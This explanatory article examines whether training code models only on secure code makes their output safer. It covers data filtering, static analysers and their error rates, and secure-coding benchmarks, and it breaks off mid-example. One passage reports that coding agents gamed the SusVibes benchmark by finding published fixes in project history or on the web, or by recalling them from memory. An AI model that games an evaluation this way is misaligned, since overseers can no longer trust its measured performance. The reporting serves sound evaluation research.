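# Training code models only on safe code, and the security of the programs they write

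## What does it mean to train a code model only on safe code?

A code model is a language model that writes programs. Some, such as StarCoder and Code Llama, specialise in code, while others, such as the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, also do many other tasks. All of them learn programming from very large collections of source code, much of it from GitHub and similar sites. Some of that code is insecure, and code models often write insecure programs too. An obvious remedy is safe-only training, in which developers remove all the code they judge insecure and train the model on the rest.

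How much this can do depends partly on where in the making of a model developers apply it.

### How developers make a code model

The first stage is pretraining. Developers collect source code, cut it into tokens (words, symbols and fragments of words) and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a long survey of the field, describes the goal as learning the probability of the next token given all the earlier ones. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a quantity called the cross-entropy loss, which for one text is

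loss = − Σ log P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the text. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to whatever the programmers actually wrote. No term in it stands for security. If most programmers in the collection write a certain operation in a dangerous way, the model reduces its loss by making the dangerous way likely. The same holds for a common variant in which the model fills in a missing stretch from the code on either side.

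Some code models, such as StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, are pretrained from random parameters, while others, such as Code Llama and Qwen2.5-Coder, start from an existing model and continue its pretraining on more code. This matters for safe-only training because filtering only the added code does not remove what the existing model already learned from unfiltered code.

Supervised fine-tuning follows pretraining and trains the model on chosen examples, each pairing a request with a good answer. Many developers then add preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same request, labeled to show which is better, or reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and gets a score for each. The score can come from people, another model, or tools. For example, some developers use tools to reward code that compiles and passes its tests, and to subtract points for each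 flaw that an automatic checker reports.

Developers can select for security at each of these stages, though not in the same way. They already filter pretraining data, but mostly for other reasons. The Stack, a widely used public collection of code, includes only files with permissive licences and leaves out duplicates, and programmers could also withdraw their work from its second version. StarCoderData, a collection drawn from The Stack, was filtered further to remove overlap with the standard tests for code models. According to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, no widely adopted standard requires the makers of a dataset to screen it for known kinds of security flaw.

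Fine-tuning sets are smaller, so a developer can vet them more closely. Preference training includes insecure code on purpose. A typical item consists of a request, a secure answer marked as preferred and an insecure answer marked as rejected. Strict safe-only training rules this out. In reinforcement learning, there may be no fixed set of answers to filter, because the model writes them during training and the developer influences the model through how those answers are scored.

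### Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and the tools that look for them

Someone has to define insecure code before removing it. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner did not intend. The more formal definition in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) requires that someone can exploit the flaw. Exploiting it must also harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, by exposing data, corrupting it or putting a service out of action, or else the flaw is an ordinary bug.

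Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public register of specific vulnerabilities found in real products. Software suppliers, researchers and other authorised bodies give each vulnerability an identifier and publish a record of it. The register covers only what people have found and disclosed, so code may have no CVE entry simply because nobody has examined it.

A second catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists types of mistake and is maintained by the American non-profit organisation MITRE. MITRE's *New to CWE* gives the example of CWE-798, the use of hard-coded credentials, in which a programmer writes a password into the source code, where the product's administrators cannot change it. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) describes another, CWE-117 or log injection, in which a program writes outside input to a log without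 neutralising line breaks, so an attacker can forge entries. A CWE entry links the two catalogues by listing CVE records as real cases of the mistake it describes. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that "under certain circumstances" could contribute to a vulnerability, so code can contain a weakness without making the product vulnerable.

The textbook example is SQL injection, CWE-89. SQL is the language in which most programs put questions to a database. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, sets an unsafe query beside a safe one in the programming language Java. The same contrast in Python looks like this:

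```python
# Unsafe: the name becomes part of the command
db.execute("SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE owner = '" + name + "'")

# Safe: the name travels separately, as a parameter
db.execute("SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE owner = ?", (name,))
```

For a customer called Smith, both lines return the same balance. The first line fails for a customer called O'Brien, because the apostrophe ends the quoted text early and the database tries to read the rest of the name as part of the command. An attacker can use this to enter text that changes what the command does. In the second line, the programmer sets the command in advance and the question mark holds a place for the name, which the database treats as data whatever it contains.

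Both versions would pass an ordinary test that uses ordinary names. Researchers therefore have to measure security separately from whether a program works, as Santos de Moura and colleagues point out. A security score also means little without a check that the code does its job, because a program that does nothing has no injection flaw.

The Python documentation once showed a similar pair of queries, with a comment warning readers never to use the first. Mor (2016), in *sqlite documentation bug*, complained that someone skimming the page might copy the wrong one, and asked that the page show only the secure example. Safe-only training applies the same idea to a model instead of human readers.

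Two kinds of tool can tell such versions apart. Static analysers, such as Semgrep, Bandit and CodeQL, look for flaws in code without running it. Bandit, which handles Python, parses a file into a tree of its grammatical parts and checks the tree against a set of rules for risky constructions (Xia and Alalfi, 2025, *Taught by the Flawed*). A query assembled from strings can match such a rule. The method is quick and works on a single function. But the rules are general patterns written by people, and static analysers flag harmless code and miss real flaws, according to *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025). Their accuracy also varies with the programming language.

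An exploit test runs the finished program and checks whether a given flaw can be triggered. For example, to test for path traversal, a flaw that lets a request reach files it should not, a tester can plant a random string on the machine running the program and see whether the test retrieves it. If it does, the program has the flaw, so von Arx and colleagues say the method produces no false alarms. A program that passes may still be insecure, because the tests check only for flaws their designer had in mind. The share of programs that pass is therefore an upper limit on the share that are secure.

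Exploit tests give better evidence about the security of a finished program, but they are hard to use for filtering training data. They require code that runs, and each specification needs its own tests. Training collections contain huge numbers of files and isolated functions, many of which can't run on their own. Developers who want to clean such a collection therefore rely mostly on pattern rules, classifiers trained to recognise insecure code, and manual checks of a small sample. As a result, "safe" in safe-only training usually means that a tool scanned the code and flagged nothing.

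### Clean data as a guarantee, and clean data as a help

The strong form of the proposal is that a model that has never seen an insecure example will not write an insecure program. The weak form is that clean data makes insecure programs rarer. If the strong form were true, a company could put its effort into the training data and then trust what the model writes. If only the weak form is true, somebody still has to check every program that matters, though they will find fewer flaws.

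Xia and Alalfi make the case for cleaning most directly. They argue that developers train code models on public repositories that nobody has systematically audited for security, and that the models reproduce the vulnerable patterns in that code. They propose training only on functions in which a static analyser detects no vulnerability, so that the model does not learn insecure patterns. That reasoning comes close to the strong form, but they set out to test the weak one, whether insecure output becomes less likely. They also warned in advance that the analyser would likely discard some secure code by mistake, and that a smaller, less varied collection might leave the model worse at writing programs that work.

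Another argument is that it is better to remove insecure examples early than to train against them later. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* traces the insecurity of code models to their pretraining data and describes later correction as an uphill battle against habits the model has already absorbed. The survey is not entirely consistent, however. A few pages later, it argues that the way to get secure code models is targeted training after pretraining, because imitating common code will never by itself favour secure code.

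More recent recommendations are modest. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) suggests that makers of code models consider filtering their datasets with static analysis tools to make weaknesses less likely. In *Bridging Generation and Training*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 114 papers on how the quality of training data relates to the quality of generated code. They accept the basic reason for cleaning the data, that its patterns influence the patterns a model reproduces. But the model's design, the later stages of training, the wording of the request and the surrounding code also affect the output, so they treat data curation as one layer of protection among several.

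None of these papers defends the strong form outright, but it is worth examining because it is what the phrase "train only on safe code" suggests to most people, and because the reasoning behind it is natural. If a model imitates its examples, and insecure programs come from insecure examples, then removing those examples leaves the model nothing insecure to imitate. This reasoning could fail in three places.

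The filter may miss flaws, because a static analyser finds only what its rules describe. An insecure function that matches no rule stays in the collection as safe code, and the model learns from it as before. The developers have then only approximated safe-only training, and how closely depends on the tool.

The same code can be safe in one program and unsafe in another. Joining strings to build a database query is the standard mistake, but OWASP describes a case where it is acceptable. A parameter cannot stand in for a table name, so a program that has to choose between tables may join the name into the query, provided the name comes from a fixed list in the program's own code. In a program that takes the name straight from a web form, the same line is an injection flaw. The line's safety depends on a precondition, something that must be true when the code is called for it to behave safely.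 Here the precondition is that the name comes from the fixed list, which is not part of the line. A filter that sees only the line therefore cannot determine whether it is safe. Keeping the line may teach the model to use it without the list, but removing it discards sound code.

Finally, the model may make errors that were not in any training example, so removing insecure examples cannot prevent them. A code model is useful because it writes new programs, but nothing in the loss formula ensures that those programs are correct. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* distinguishes such errors from the copying of existing flaws. Models sometimes call functions that do not exist, or use real ones in ways that look plausible but are wrong, and some of these mistakes create security holes.

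Better tools could in principle solve the problem of missed flaws. They would help much less with a function whose safety depends on the code that calls it, and not at all with a mistake the model makes by itself. The weak form of the claim could still hold despite all three problems, since a filter that removes some bad examples may do some good, but experiments are needed to show whether it does, and how much. The next sections examine the evidence for each of these possibilities, beginning with how often models write insecure code.

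## How often is model-written code insecure?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the top score in two tests of secure coding. 68% of its programs were secure in a test run by the American security company Veracode, and 24% were in SusVibes. The tests use different tasks and methods of detecting flaws, and only SusVibes requires that the program also work. Rates of insecure code vary this much throughout the field, and they are hard to interpret without knowing how each test was built.

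### Veracode's tests of single functions

Veracode has tested new models in the same way since July 2025. According to its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), each task is a single function in Java, JavaScript, C# or Python with part of its body missing. A comment in the gap describes what the missing code should do, and the model writes that code. The instructions do not mention security. Each gap has at least one secure solution and at least one insecure one.

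The tasks cover four flaws. SQL injection and log injection came up in the previous section. The third is the use of a weak or broken cryptographic algorithm. The fourth is cross-site scripting, in which a program puts outside text into a web page without neutralising it, so an attacker's text can run as code in another visitor's browser. Veracode wrote five tasks for each combination of the four flaws and four languages, for a total of 80.

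Veracode compiles the completed function if necessary and runs its own static analyser on it. The security pass rate is the share of tasks in which the analyser does not find the flaw. The test does not check whether the function does what the comment describes.

The average pass rate was 55% in the first report and still about 55% in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). In the summer 2026 report, it was 56% for eleven recent models. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%, and six of the eleven scored between 50% and 53%. Over roughly the same period, the share of model answers that compile rose from about half in 2023 to almost all.

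The average finally moved in the autumn, when Veracode (2026) reported 62% in a press release of 29 October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol shared first place at 73%. The weakest models still scored between 44% and 50%, according to Vonk's (2026) close reading of the October results, *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*.

The average has probably improved, but perhaps by less than the figures suggest. Veracode tested 18 models in October and 11 in the summer, so, as Vonk points out, part of the rise may come from adding stronger models to the list. The record is also doubtful. The press release gives the previous high as 68%, but Veracode had measured 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. In a test of 80 tasks, each task is worth 1.25 percentage points, so the best score has hardly changed in a year. More models now come near it, though. In October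 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 59%, well behind OpenAI's models.

Small differences between models don't mean much. If the 80 tasks are treated as a random sample, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The breakdowns use even fewer tasks. In August 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70% overall. In Python it scored 85%, up from GPT-5.5's 70%. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* treats this 15-point gain as the main finding, but there are only 20 Python tasks, so the gain amounts to three more secure answers.

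Pass rates differ between types of flaw by far more than chance would explain. In the summer report, the average pass rate was 87% for cryptography and 83% for SQL injection, but 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection. In October, the rate for cross-site scripting rose to 18%, and the others changed by about a percentage point or less.

Vonk noticed that these numbers are inconsistent. The four October figures average 50.4%, well below the headline figure of 62%. Since each flaw has the same number of tasks, the two averages should agree. The summer report has the same mismatch: its four flaws average 49%, while the scores of its eleven models average 56%. Most likely, the headline figure covers only the newest models, while the figures for each flaw include every model tested since the series began.

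If so, the breakdown hides recent progress. The pooled average for cross-site scripting includes more than a hundred older models, so 18 new models could raise it from 15% to 18% only by passing about a third of the tasks, roughly double the older average. The few published scores for single models fit this, since GPT-5.5 passed 50% of the cross-site scripting tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 60%. The same calculation suggests almost no progress on log injection.

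Log injection is a hard case partly because of the test's design. A query with parameters is safer than one joined from strings wherever the data comes from, so a model can learn to always write the safe version. Whether a value is safe to log depends on where it came from and whether other code has already cleaned it, and a model that sees only one function often lacks this information. It could pass the test by neutralising every value as a precaution, but code that fails might be harmless in a program that cleans its input elsewhere. The 12% therefore measures how often models take the precaution, which is not quite the same as how often they avoid creating a vulnerability.

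Other differences between models are small. In the summer report, models with more than 100 billion parameters had an average pass rate of 53%, and smaller ones 51%. Models specialised for code averaged 51%, against 52% for general-purpose models. Models that reason step by step before answering did somewhat better, at 56% against 51%. Python had the highest pass rate at 63% and Java by far the lowest at 30%. Veracode suspects that models learned insecure patterns from old Java code, which would support cleaning the training data, but it has not tested this.

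Veracode has a commercial interest in the results. *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), its press release for the summer report, ends by recommending the company's scanning and repair products to anyone who uses AI-written code. Veracode also sells the static analyser it used to check the models' code. The company says it chose flaws that the analyser detects very accurately, so that nobody needs to review the results by hand.

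### Code that works and code that is also secure

A July 2026 study required programs to be both correct and secure. Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report ran it with funding from Checkmarx, another company that sells application security. Checkmarx said it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*).

Kabanov tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 tasks from two existing benchmarks, CyberSecEval, which consists of short pieces of code, and SusVibes, which requires changes to real projects. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation of models. But only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to expose. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the working programs contained that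 flaw.

Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main reason models write insecure code. When Kabanov asked the models directly, they could often name the right defence. In several cases a model described the defence in its planning notes and then wrote the program without it.

Kabanov also tried to make the same models write more secure code. A reminder to follow good security practice raised the share of secure, working answers on the repository tasks by 1 to 8 percentage points. Telling the models to reason harder did not improve security, and it halved the number of working solutions. This seems to conflict with Veracode's finding that reasoning models do better, though Veracode compared different models and Kabanov changed the effort of the same ones. More structured help had a larger effect. When the models first had to write a threat model, an account of how someone might attack the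 program, the share rose to 43–49%. A separate security review afterwards brought it to 47–56%, but used four to five times as much computation as writing the code alone.

### Whole applications and real projects

BaxBench, published in 2025, has models write the complete server side of a small web application. A table by von Arx and colleagues shows that its scenarios include a forum, a login service and a PDF-to-text converter. The benchmark runs functional tests on each finished application, then attacks it with exploits written by security experts. When BaxBench came out, the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote a functionally correct application 62% of the time. On average across models, the exploits succeeded against about half of the functionally correct programs.

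Results from October 2026 are better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three runs of 28 scenarios each, using the popular Python frameworks FastAPI and Flask. Without any security reminder, 16 to 18 of the 28 applications in each run (57% to 64%) worked and withstood every exploit. About a third of the working applications still had a flaw that a test could exploit. These results are only loosely comparable with the original 2025 figures, which cover many frameworks, including less popular ones in which models do worse.

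The lowest scores come from SusVibes, a test for agents introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). An agent is a model that can also read files, run commands and revise its work. "Vibe coding" means describing a program to an agent and accepting what it writes with little review.

Zhao and colleagues started from more than 20,000 changes that programmers had made to open-source projects to fix vulnerabilities. For each suitable change, they took the version just before the fix and deleted the insecure feature. They then had an agent write a request describing what the feature should do, without mentioning security, and the agent under test had to rebuild the feature. In the paper's main example, the feature is a function that verifies passwords.

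Each project supplied its own tests. The tests that existed before the fix check whether the feature works, and the tests programmers added with the fix check whether the vulnerability is gone. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the original insecure version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the repaired version passed both. They also read all the security tests and rewrote any that would reject a different but equally secure solution.

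The result was 186 tasks covering 79 types of weakness. The tasks are much larger than Veracode's. The average project has about 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solution changes 175 of them.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve combinations of agent program and model. The best, SWE-Agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were also secure. The average secure share across all twelve combinations was below 10%. Naming the type of weakness to avoid raised security by about three percentage points but reduced the share of working code by as much as seven.

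Endor Labs, which also sells security tools, now maintains a leaderboard based on an extended version with 200 tasks. By spring 2026, agents had become much better at writing working features, but the best secure score in Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* was only 17.3%, achieved by Codex running GPT-5.4. Hyrax (2026) reported that in June, Cursor with GPT-5.5 reached 24.0% on the same leaderboard and Claude Fable 5 reached 19.0%.

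Endor Labs also found that agents often cheated by looking up the published fix when they could see the project's history or search the web. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes two forms of cheating that earlier safeguards had missed. Some agents found traces of the fix in their working files, and others reproduced it from memory, presumably having seen it in training. Endor Labs re-evaluated the inflated scores, and the wide gap between working and secure code remained. Reproducing a fix from memory raises the score because the model has learned secure code, but it has learned it only for projects whose mistakes someone has already fixed in public.

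### Two rates from the same programs

Researchers can count secure programs as a share of all tasks, or as a share of the programs that work. In one run from the October BaxBench results in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, a model wrote 28 applications. Of these, 26 worked, and 17 of the 26 also withstood the exploits, so the secure share was 61% of all the applications, or 65% of the working ones.

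- As a share of all tasks, 17 ÷ 28 = 61% were secure.
- As a share of working programs, 17 ÷ 26 = 65% were secure.

The two rates are close here because nearly all the applications worked. In a second version of the run, the model was also given security requirements, and 18 of the 21 working applications were secure. The share of all tasks that produced a working and secure application rose only from 61% to 64%, which is one more application. The share of working applications that were secure rose from 65% to 86%.

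Both rates are correct. The number of working but insecure applications fell from nine to three, a large improvement for someone who would have put all of them online. But the number that did not work rose from two to seven, so a customer who needed all 28 applications gained very little. The paper calls the share of working programs merely descriptive, because the two groups contain different applications. Anyone who evaluates a method for making models more secure faces this problem.

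On SusVibes, the choice of rate can change the ranking. The last column of the table below is the share of secure solutions divided by the share that work. The figures for Claude 4 Sonnet come from the original paper and the rest from the extended version. Those for Gemini 2.5 Pro are on Endor Labs' leaderboard.

| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure among those that work |
|---|---|---|---|
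| SWE-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.7% | 4.5% | 22% |
| SWE-Agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.8% | 19.0% | 32% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |

GPT-5.5 solved more tasks securely than Claude Fable 5, but a working solution from Fable 5 was a little more likely to be secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at most tasks, yet its working code was secure more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6's. This may be because it solved only the easier tasks, where there was less to get wrong.

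### Why the tests disagree

All of these benchmarks use tasks in which a flaw is possible, and most use tasks chosen because a flaw is likely. Much ordinary code, such as a function that sorts a list, cannot contain SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaws. The results therefore do not measure the share of all model-written code that is insecure. Veracode's summer report applies its 44% failure rate to half of a codebase, on the grounds that AI now writes about half the code in teams that use it. But that rate was measured on tasks chosen to allow failure, so it cannot be extended to everything a model writes.

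The best-known early study, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* by Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), has the same limitation. It tested GitHub Copilot, one of the first widely used code models, on 89 scenarios written around weaknesses from MITRE's list of the most dangerous ones. About 40% of the 1,689 programs collected were vulnerable, according to checks done mainly with CodeQL. The AI Downside's *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (2026) concludes from this result and Veracode's first one that independent research keeps finding a rate of 40% to 45%. But the two studies used different tasks, languages and analysers, so their similar rates are weak evidence about code in general.

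A later study, *How secure is AI-generated code* (Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues, 2024), had nine models write simple C programs from neutral requests that weren't built around particular flaws. Of the about 331,000 programs that compiled, at least 62% were vulnerable. The rate is high in large part because of the language and the method. Programmers manage memory by hand in C, so even a short program that reads a line of text can write past the end of the space reserved for it. The study also used formal verification, in which a tool searches mathematically for an input that makes the program misbehave. This finds errors that a pattern rule would miss, including many that would be hard to exploit in such small programs.

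The measured rate of insecure code can be too high or too low, depending on how a test detects flaws. Static analysers raise the rate when they flag safe code, and tests lower it when they miss flaws they don't check for. Each Veracode task checks for one of four flaws, so a function that avoids SQL injection can pass even if it has another weakness. BaxBench covers 13 types of weakness and SusVibes covers 79, but each SusVibes task has on average only three or four security tests, aimed at the vulnerability that the project once had.

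Larger tasks also give a model more chances to make a security mistake. A Veracode task usually depends on one choice, such as whether to use a parameter in a query, while a whole feature may involve several. If a model gets each choice right 80% of the time, and the choices are independent, it gets three out of three right only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This partly explains why a model can pass most of Veracode's tasks and fail most of those in SusVibes. The difference also arises because SusVibes counts a program that does not work as a failure, and because of how it selects its tasks.

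### Comparisons with human programmers

People also write insecure code, so a high failure rate does not show that models are worse than the programmers they assist. SusVibes cannot be used to compare the two, because it includes only tasks that a programmer once got wrong. The original human solutions would therefore score 0%. An agent that scores 24% has avoided some of those programmers' mistakes, but nobody knows how many mistakes it would make on tasks they got right.

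In *Is GitHub's Copilot as bad as humans at introducing vulnerabilities in code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) gave Copilot the code surrounding known vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. Copilot reproduced the original flaw about 33% of the time and the later fix about 25% of the time. The remaining suggestions matched neither. So Copilot did not always repeat the programmers' errors.

Experiments that give the same task to people with and without an assistant are a fairer comparison, though they measure the programmer and model together. In a Stanford study described in The AI Downside, developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more confident that it was secure. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) found a much smaller effect. The researchers asked 58 student programmers to write a shopping list program in C, some with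 an assistant and some without. The assisted group's rate of critical security bugs was no more than 10% higher than the other group's.

Both experiments used assistants from the early 2020s, which are far weaker than current models, and neither involved agents that write most of a program by themselves. The experiments don't show whether an experienced programmer today would do better than the models' 62% average on Veracode's tasks, and Veracode's report compares models only with one another.

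### Vulnerabilities in released software

The problem can also be measured by checking whether an AI tool wrote the faulty code behind vulnerabilities in real products, as Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar does using CVE records. The advantage over a benchmark is that every flaw was found in released software, and nobody chose the programming task to provoke it.

Attributing a vulnerability to an AI tool is difficult. An investigator has to find the change that fixed the vulnerability, trace the faulty lines back to the change that introduced them, and then look for evidence that an AI tool took part. Some agents leave evidence, for example by adding their name as co-author of a change, but anyone can delete that line. Programmers who copy code from a chat window leave no such evidence, and outsiders cannot examine companies' private source code at all. A count based on visible traces therefore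 misses an unknown number of cases.

It can also include cases that don't belong. A co-author line shows that a tool contributed to a change, but the change may contain hundreds of lines, and the programmer may have written the faulty one. Even if the tool wrote it, the flaw may have come from the programmer's instruction.

Even a perfect count of CVEs traced to AI tools would not give a failure rate. Researchers would also need to know how much released code the tools wrote, and how often human programmers introduce similar flaws in similar code. If AI tools write more software each month, the count can rise even if their code is becoming more secure. Flaws also take time to find, so this year's records partly reflect models from earlier years.

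## Can anyone tell which training code is safe?

Before developers can train a model only on safe code, they need a way to recognise it. The easiest flaws to find are those that programmers have already corrected somewhere.

### Known flaws in The Stack

In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) looked for such flaws in The Stack v2, which contains about 583 million distinct file versions. Programmers usually keep their code in Git, a version-control system that stores every state of every file, along with a short message explaining each change. A file in a training collection is one of these states. If the next state came with a message such as "fix crash on empty input", the earlier one probably contains that bug.

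Finding a file's next state is hard because programmers copy files between projects, and a copy may never get the fix. So Jahanshahi and Mockus used World of Code, a research archive of the version histories of nearly all public projects. Git computes a fingerprint from a file's content, so identical copies have the same fingerprint in every project. The researchers looked up the fingerprints of the files in The Stack v2 and collected the changes across the archive that replaced any of those files with a newer version. They then searched the messages of those changes for words such as "fix", "bug" and "error", and for CVE numbers.

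In a random sample of one in every 128 file versions from The Stack v2, a code collection released in 2024, 17% had a newer version, and 17% of those updates were bug fixes. That comes to about 3% of the collection, or about 17 million file versions with a published fix. Half of the updates dated from mid-2020 or earlier, so many of the fixes had been public for years when the collection came out.

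Jahanshahi and Mockus looked for known vulnerabilities in all 87 million file versions in a smaller, cleaned edition of the collection. They found 19,944 versions that programmers had later changed in fixes that named a CVE, and these fixes named 6,947 different CVEs.

That is only one file version in about 4,400, but the method misses many vulnerabilities. It can't find those that nobody has discovered, or those whose fix message leaves out the CVE number. In the full collection, 58% of file versions were originals that nobody had ever changed, so version history can't be used to judge their security. The method also raises some false alarms. Three of the 20 supposed bug fixes the researchers checked by hand were not clearly fixes, and a change that repairs a vulnerability often touches harmless files as well.

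Jahanshahi and Mockus suggest replacing outdated files with their newer versions instead of deleting them. This takes little effort and removes known flaws without shrinking the collection. However, they did not train a model on the updated files, and they point out that removing all buggy code would not guarantee bug-free output.

### How static analysers find flaws

For code that nobody has corrected, developers have to examine the code itself, usually with a static analyser. Many of the rules in these tools describe a path that data can take through a program. *SAGA* (Marquer, Bianculli and Briand, 2026) describes the standard pattern for injection flaws, in which untrusted data enters at a source, such as a web form, and reaches a sink, an operation where it could do harm, such as a database query. The analyser follows the data from variable to variable and raises an alert if it can reach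 a sink without passing through code that neutralises it.

Static analysis tools differ in how much of a program they use. CodeQL turns a program into a database of its syntax and data flows, then runs its rules as queries on that database. Semgrep matches patterns in source files and doesn't need to build the program first, which makes it convenient for training data. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, a 2025 paper on tampered training sets, used it to scan a collection of small, separate snippets.

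The typical errors of security scanners come from how they match code against rules. *QASecClaw* (2026) gives the example of a tool that reports SQL injection because user input appears near a database query, even though the program has already cleaned the input or passes it as a parameter. Such a false alarm can occur when the rules don't cover the function that cleans the input.

Many of the flaws that static analysers miss are missing checks. Unlike a dangerous operation, a missing check often gives a rule nothing to match, as *SPLASH* (2026) points out. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, describe one in PublicCMS, a system for running websites. A function cancelled a payment after checking that it belonged to the right site, but not that it belonged to the user. To detect this, a rule would have to specify who may cancel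 which payments, which differs between applications. In their sample of 50 recent vulnerabilities, 21 fitted no general pattern that even an ideal static analyser could use. Another seven fitted one only if a person first marked the source or sink in that particular program.

### How often the analysers are wrong

The most direct test is to compare an analyser's results with human judgement. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) makes this comparison on 1,080 programs that GPT-4o wrote for 108 security-related tasks. A trained reviewer checked every program for the weakness its task was designed to test, and a second reviewer independently checked one program per task. The two agreed almost perfectly, and they judged 39% of the programs vulnerable.

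Semgrep caught only 54% of the vulnerable programs, and about half of its alerts were false. It flagged 40% of all the programs, close to the share that were actually vulnerable, but often flagged the wrong ones. CodeQL raised fewer false alarms but caught only 34% of the vulnerable programs. Using both tools would have raised the share caught only to about 58%, because CodeQL mostly caught programs that Semgrep had also caught.

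About 420 of the 1,080 programs were vulnerable. If a developer filtered a similar collection by discarding everything Semgrep flagged, about 650 programs would remain as "safe" training code, but about 190 of them would be vulnerable. The vulnerable share would fall from 39% to 30%, and the filter would also discard about 200 sound programs. The vulnerable share in ordinary training data is probably much lower, since these tasks were built around known weaknesses.

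*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) set a harder test with code from 1,116 real C and C++ projects. The researchers collected 10,000 vulnerable snapshots and 10,000 in which programmers had fixed a vulnerability. They then ran several releases of CodeQL and of Meta's analyser Infer, and one version of Semgrep. A snapshot counted as flagged if the tool raised any relevant alert in the files that the fix changed. The table compares the results with those for the GPT-4o programs, whose false-alarm rates are estimates from the published precision and recall.

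| Code | Analyser | Vulnerable code flagged | Secure or fixed code flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs by GPT-4o | Semgrep | 54% | about 31% |
| Programs by GPT-4o | CodeQL | 34% | about 11% |
| C and C++ projects | Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |
| C and C++ projects | CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| C and C++ projects | Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| C and C++ projects | Infer, 2026 release | 8.5% | 8.9% |

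On the real projects, Semgrep and CodeQL flagged fixed code slightly more often than vulnerable code. Filtering with Semgrep would have removed nearly half of the snapshots and left the vulnerable share unchanged at about 50%. CodeQL's newer releases caught more vulnerable code than the older ones only because they flagged more code overall. Only Infer's 2024 release distinguished vulnerable code from fixed code at all, and it missed 90% of the vulnerable snapshots.

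The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tools. A vulnerable file and its fixed version may differ by only a line or two, and the fixed version can contain other flaws, so some of the "false" alarms may be correct. But some of the apparent successes were accidental. Tang and colleagues examined the cases where a tool's score had dropped most sharply between years, and only 6 of the 39 CodeQL alerts covered a line that the fix had changed.

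They also found that about 79% of the Semgrep runs had parsing problems or timeouts, even though every run reported success. So a file can pass through a filter without alerts because the analyser didn't read all of it.

Analysers do better on Python but still miss many vulnerabilities. Marquer and colleagues tested Bandit, Semgrep and two others on 108 vulnerabilities in published packages, and none detected more than 60%. Their own tool, SAGA, found all 108 with one false alarm. However, an expert has to define each type of vulnerability for it, and sometimes mark which functions handle secrets or outside input. A company can do this when checking its own product, but it is much harder for a collection drawn from millions of projects.

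The choice of tool also affects what counts as safe. In *SecDrift* (2026), Bandit flagged 515 AI-written programs, while Semgrep flagged 363 of those and no others. A developer who filtered with Semgrep alone would have kept 152 programs that Bandit flagged.

Analysers do worst on code fragments taken out of their programs, and much training data consists of such fragments. *Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis* (2024) reports that static analysis of fragments caught 6.3% of the flaws that let an attacker run system commands and 1.4% of those in which a program uses a null pointer. It caught no integer overflows and no uses of memory already released. Better rules might raise these rates, but for many fragments no rule could give the right answer, because the answer depends on information outside the fragment.

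### A division by zero

TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, once had a vulnerability of this kind, CVE-2021-29599. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, use it as their opening example. The faulty function divides a block of numbers into equal parts. The original is in C++, but its core looks like this in Python:

```python
def slice_size(input_size, num_splits):
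    if input_size % num_splits != 0:
        raise ValueError("The parts would be unequal")
    return input_size // num_splits
```

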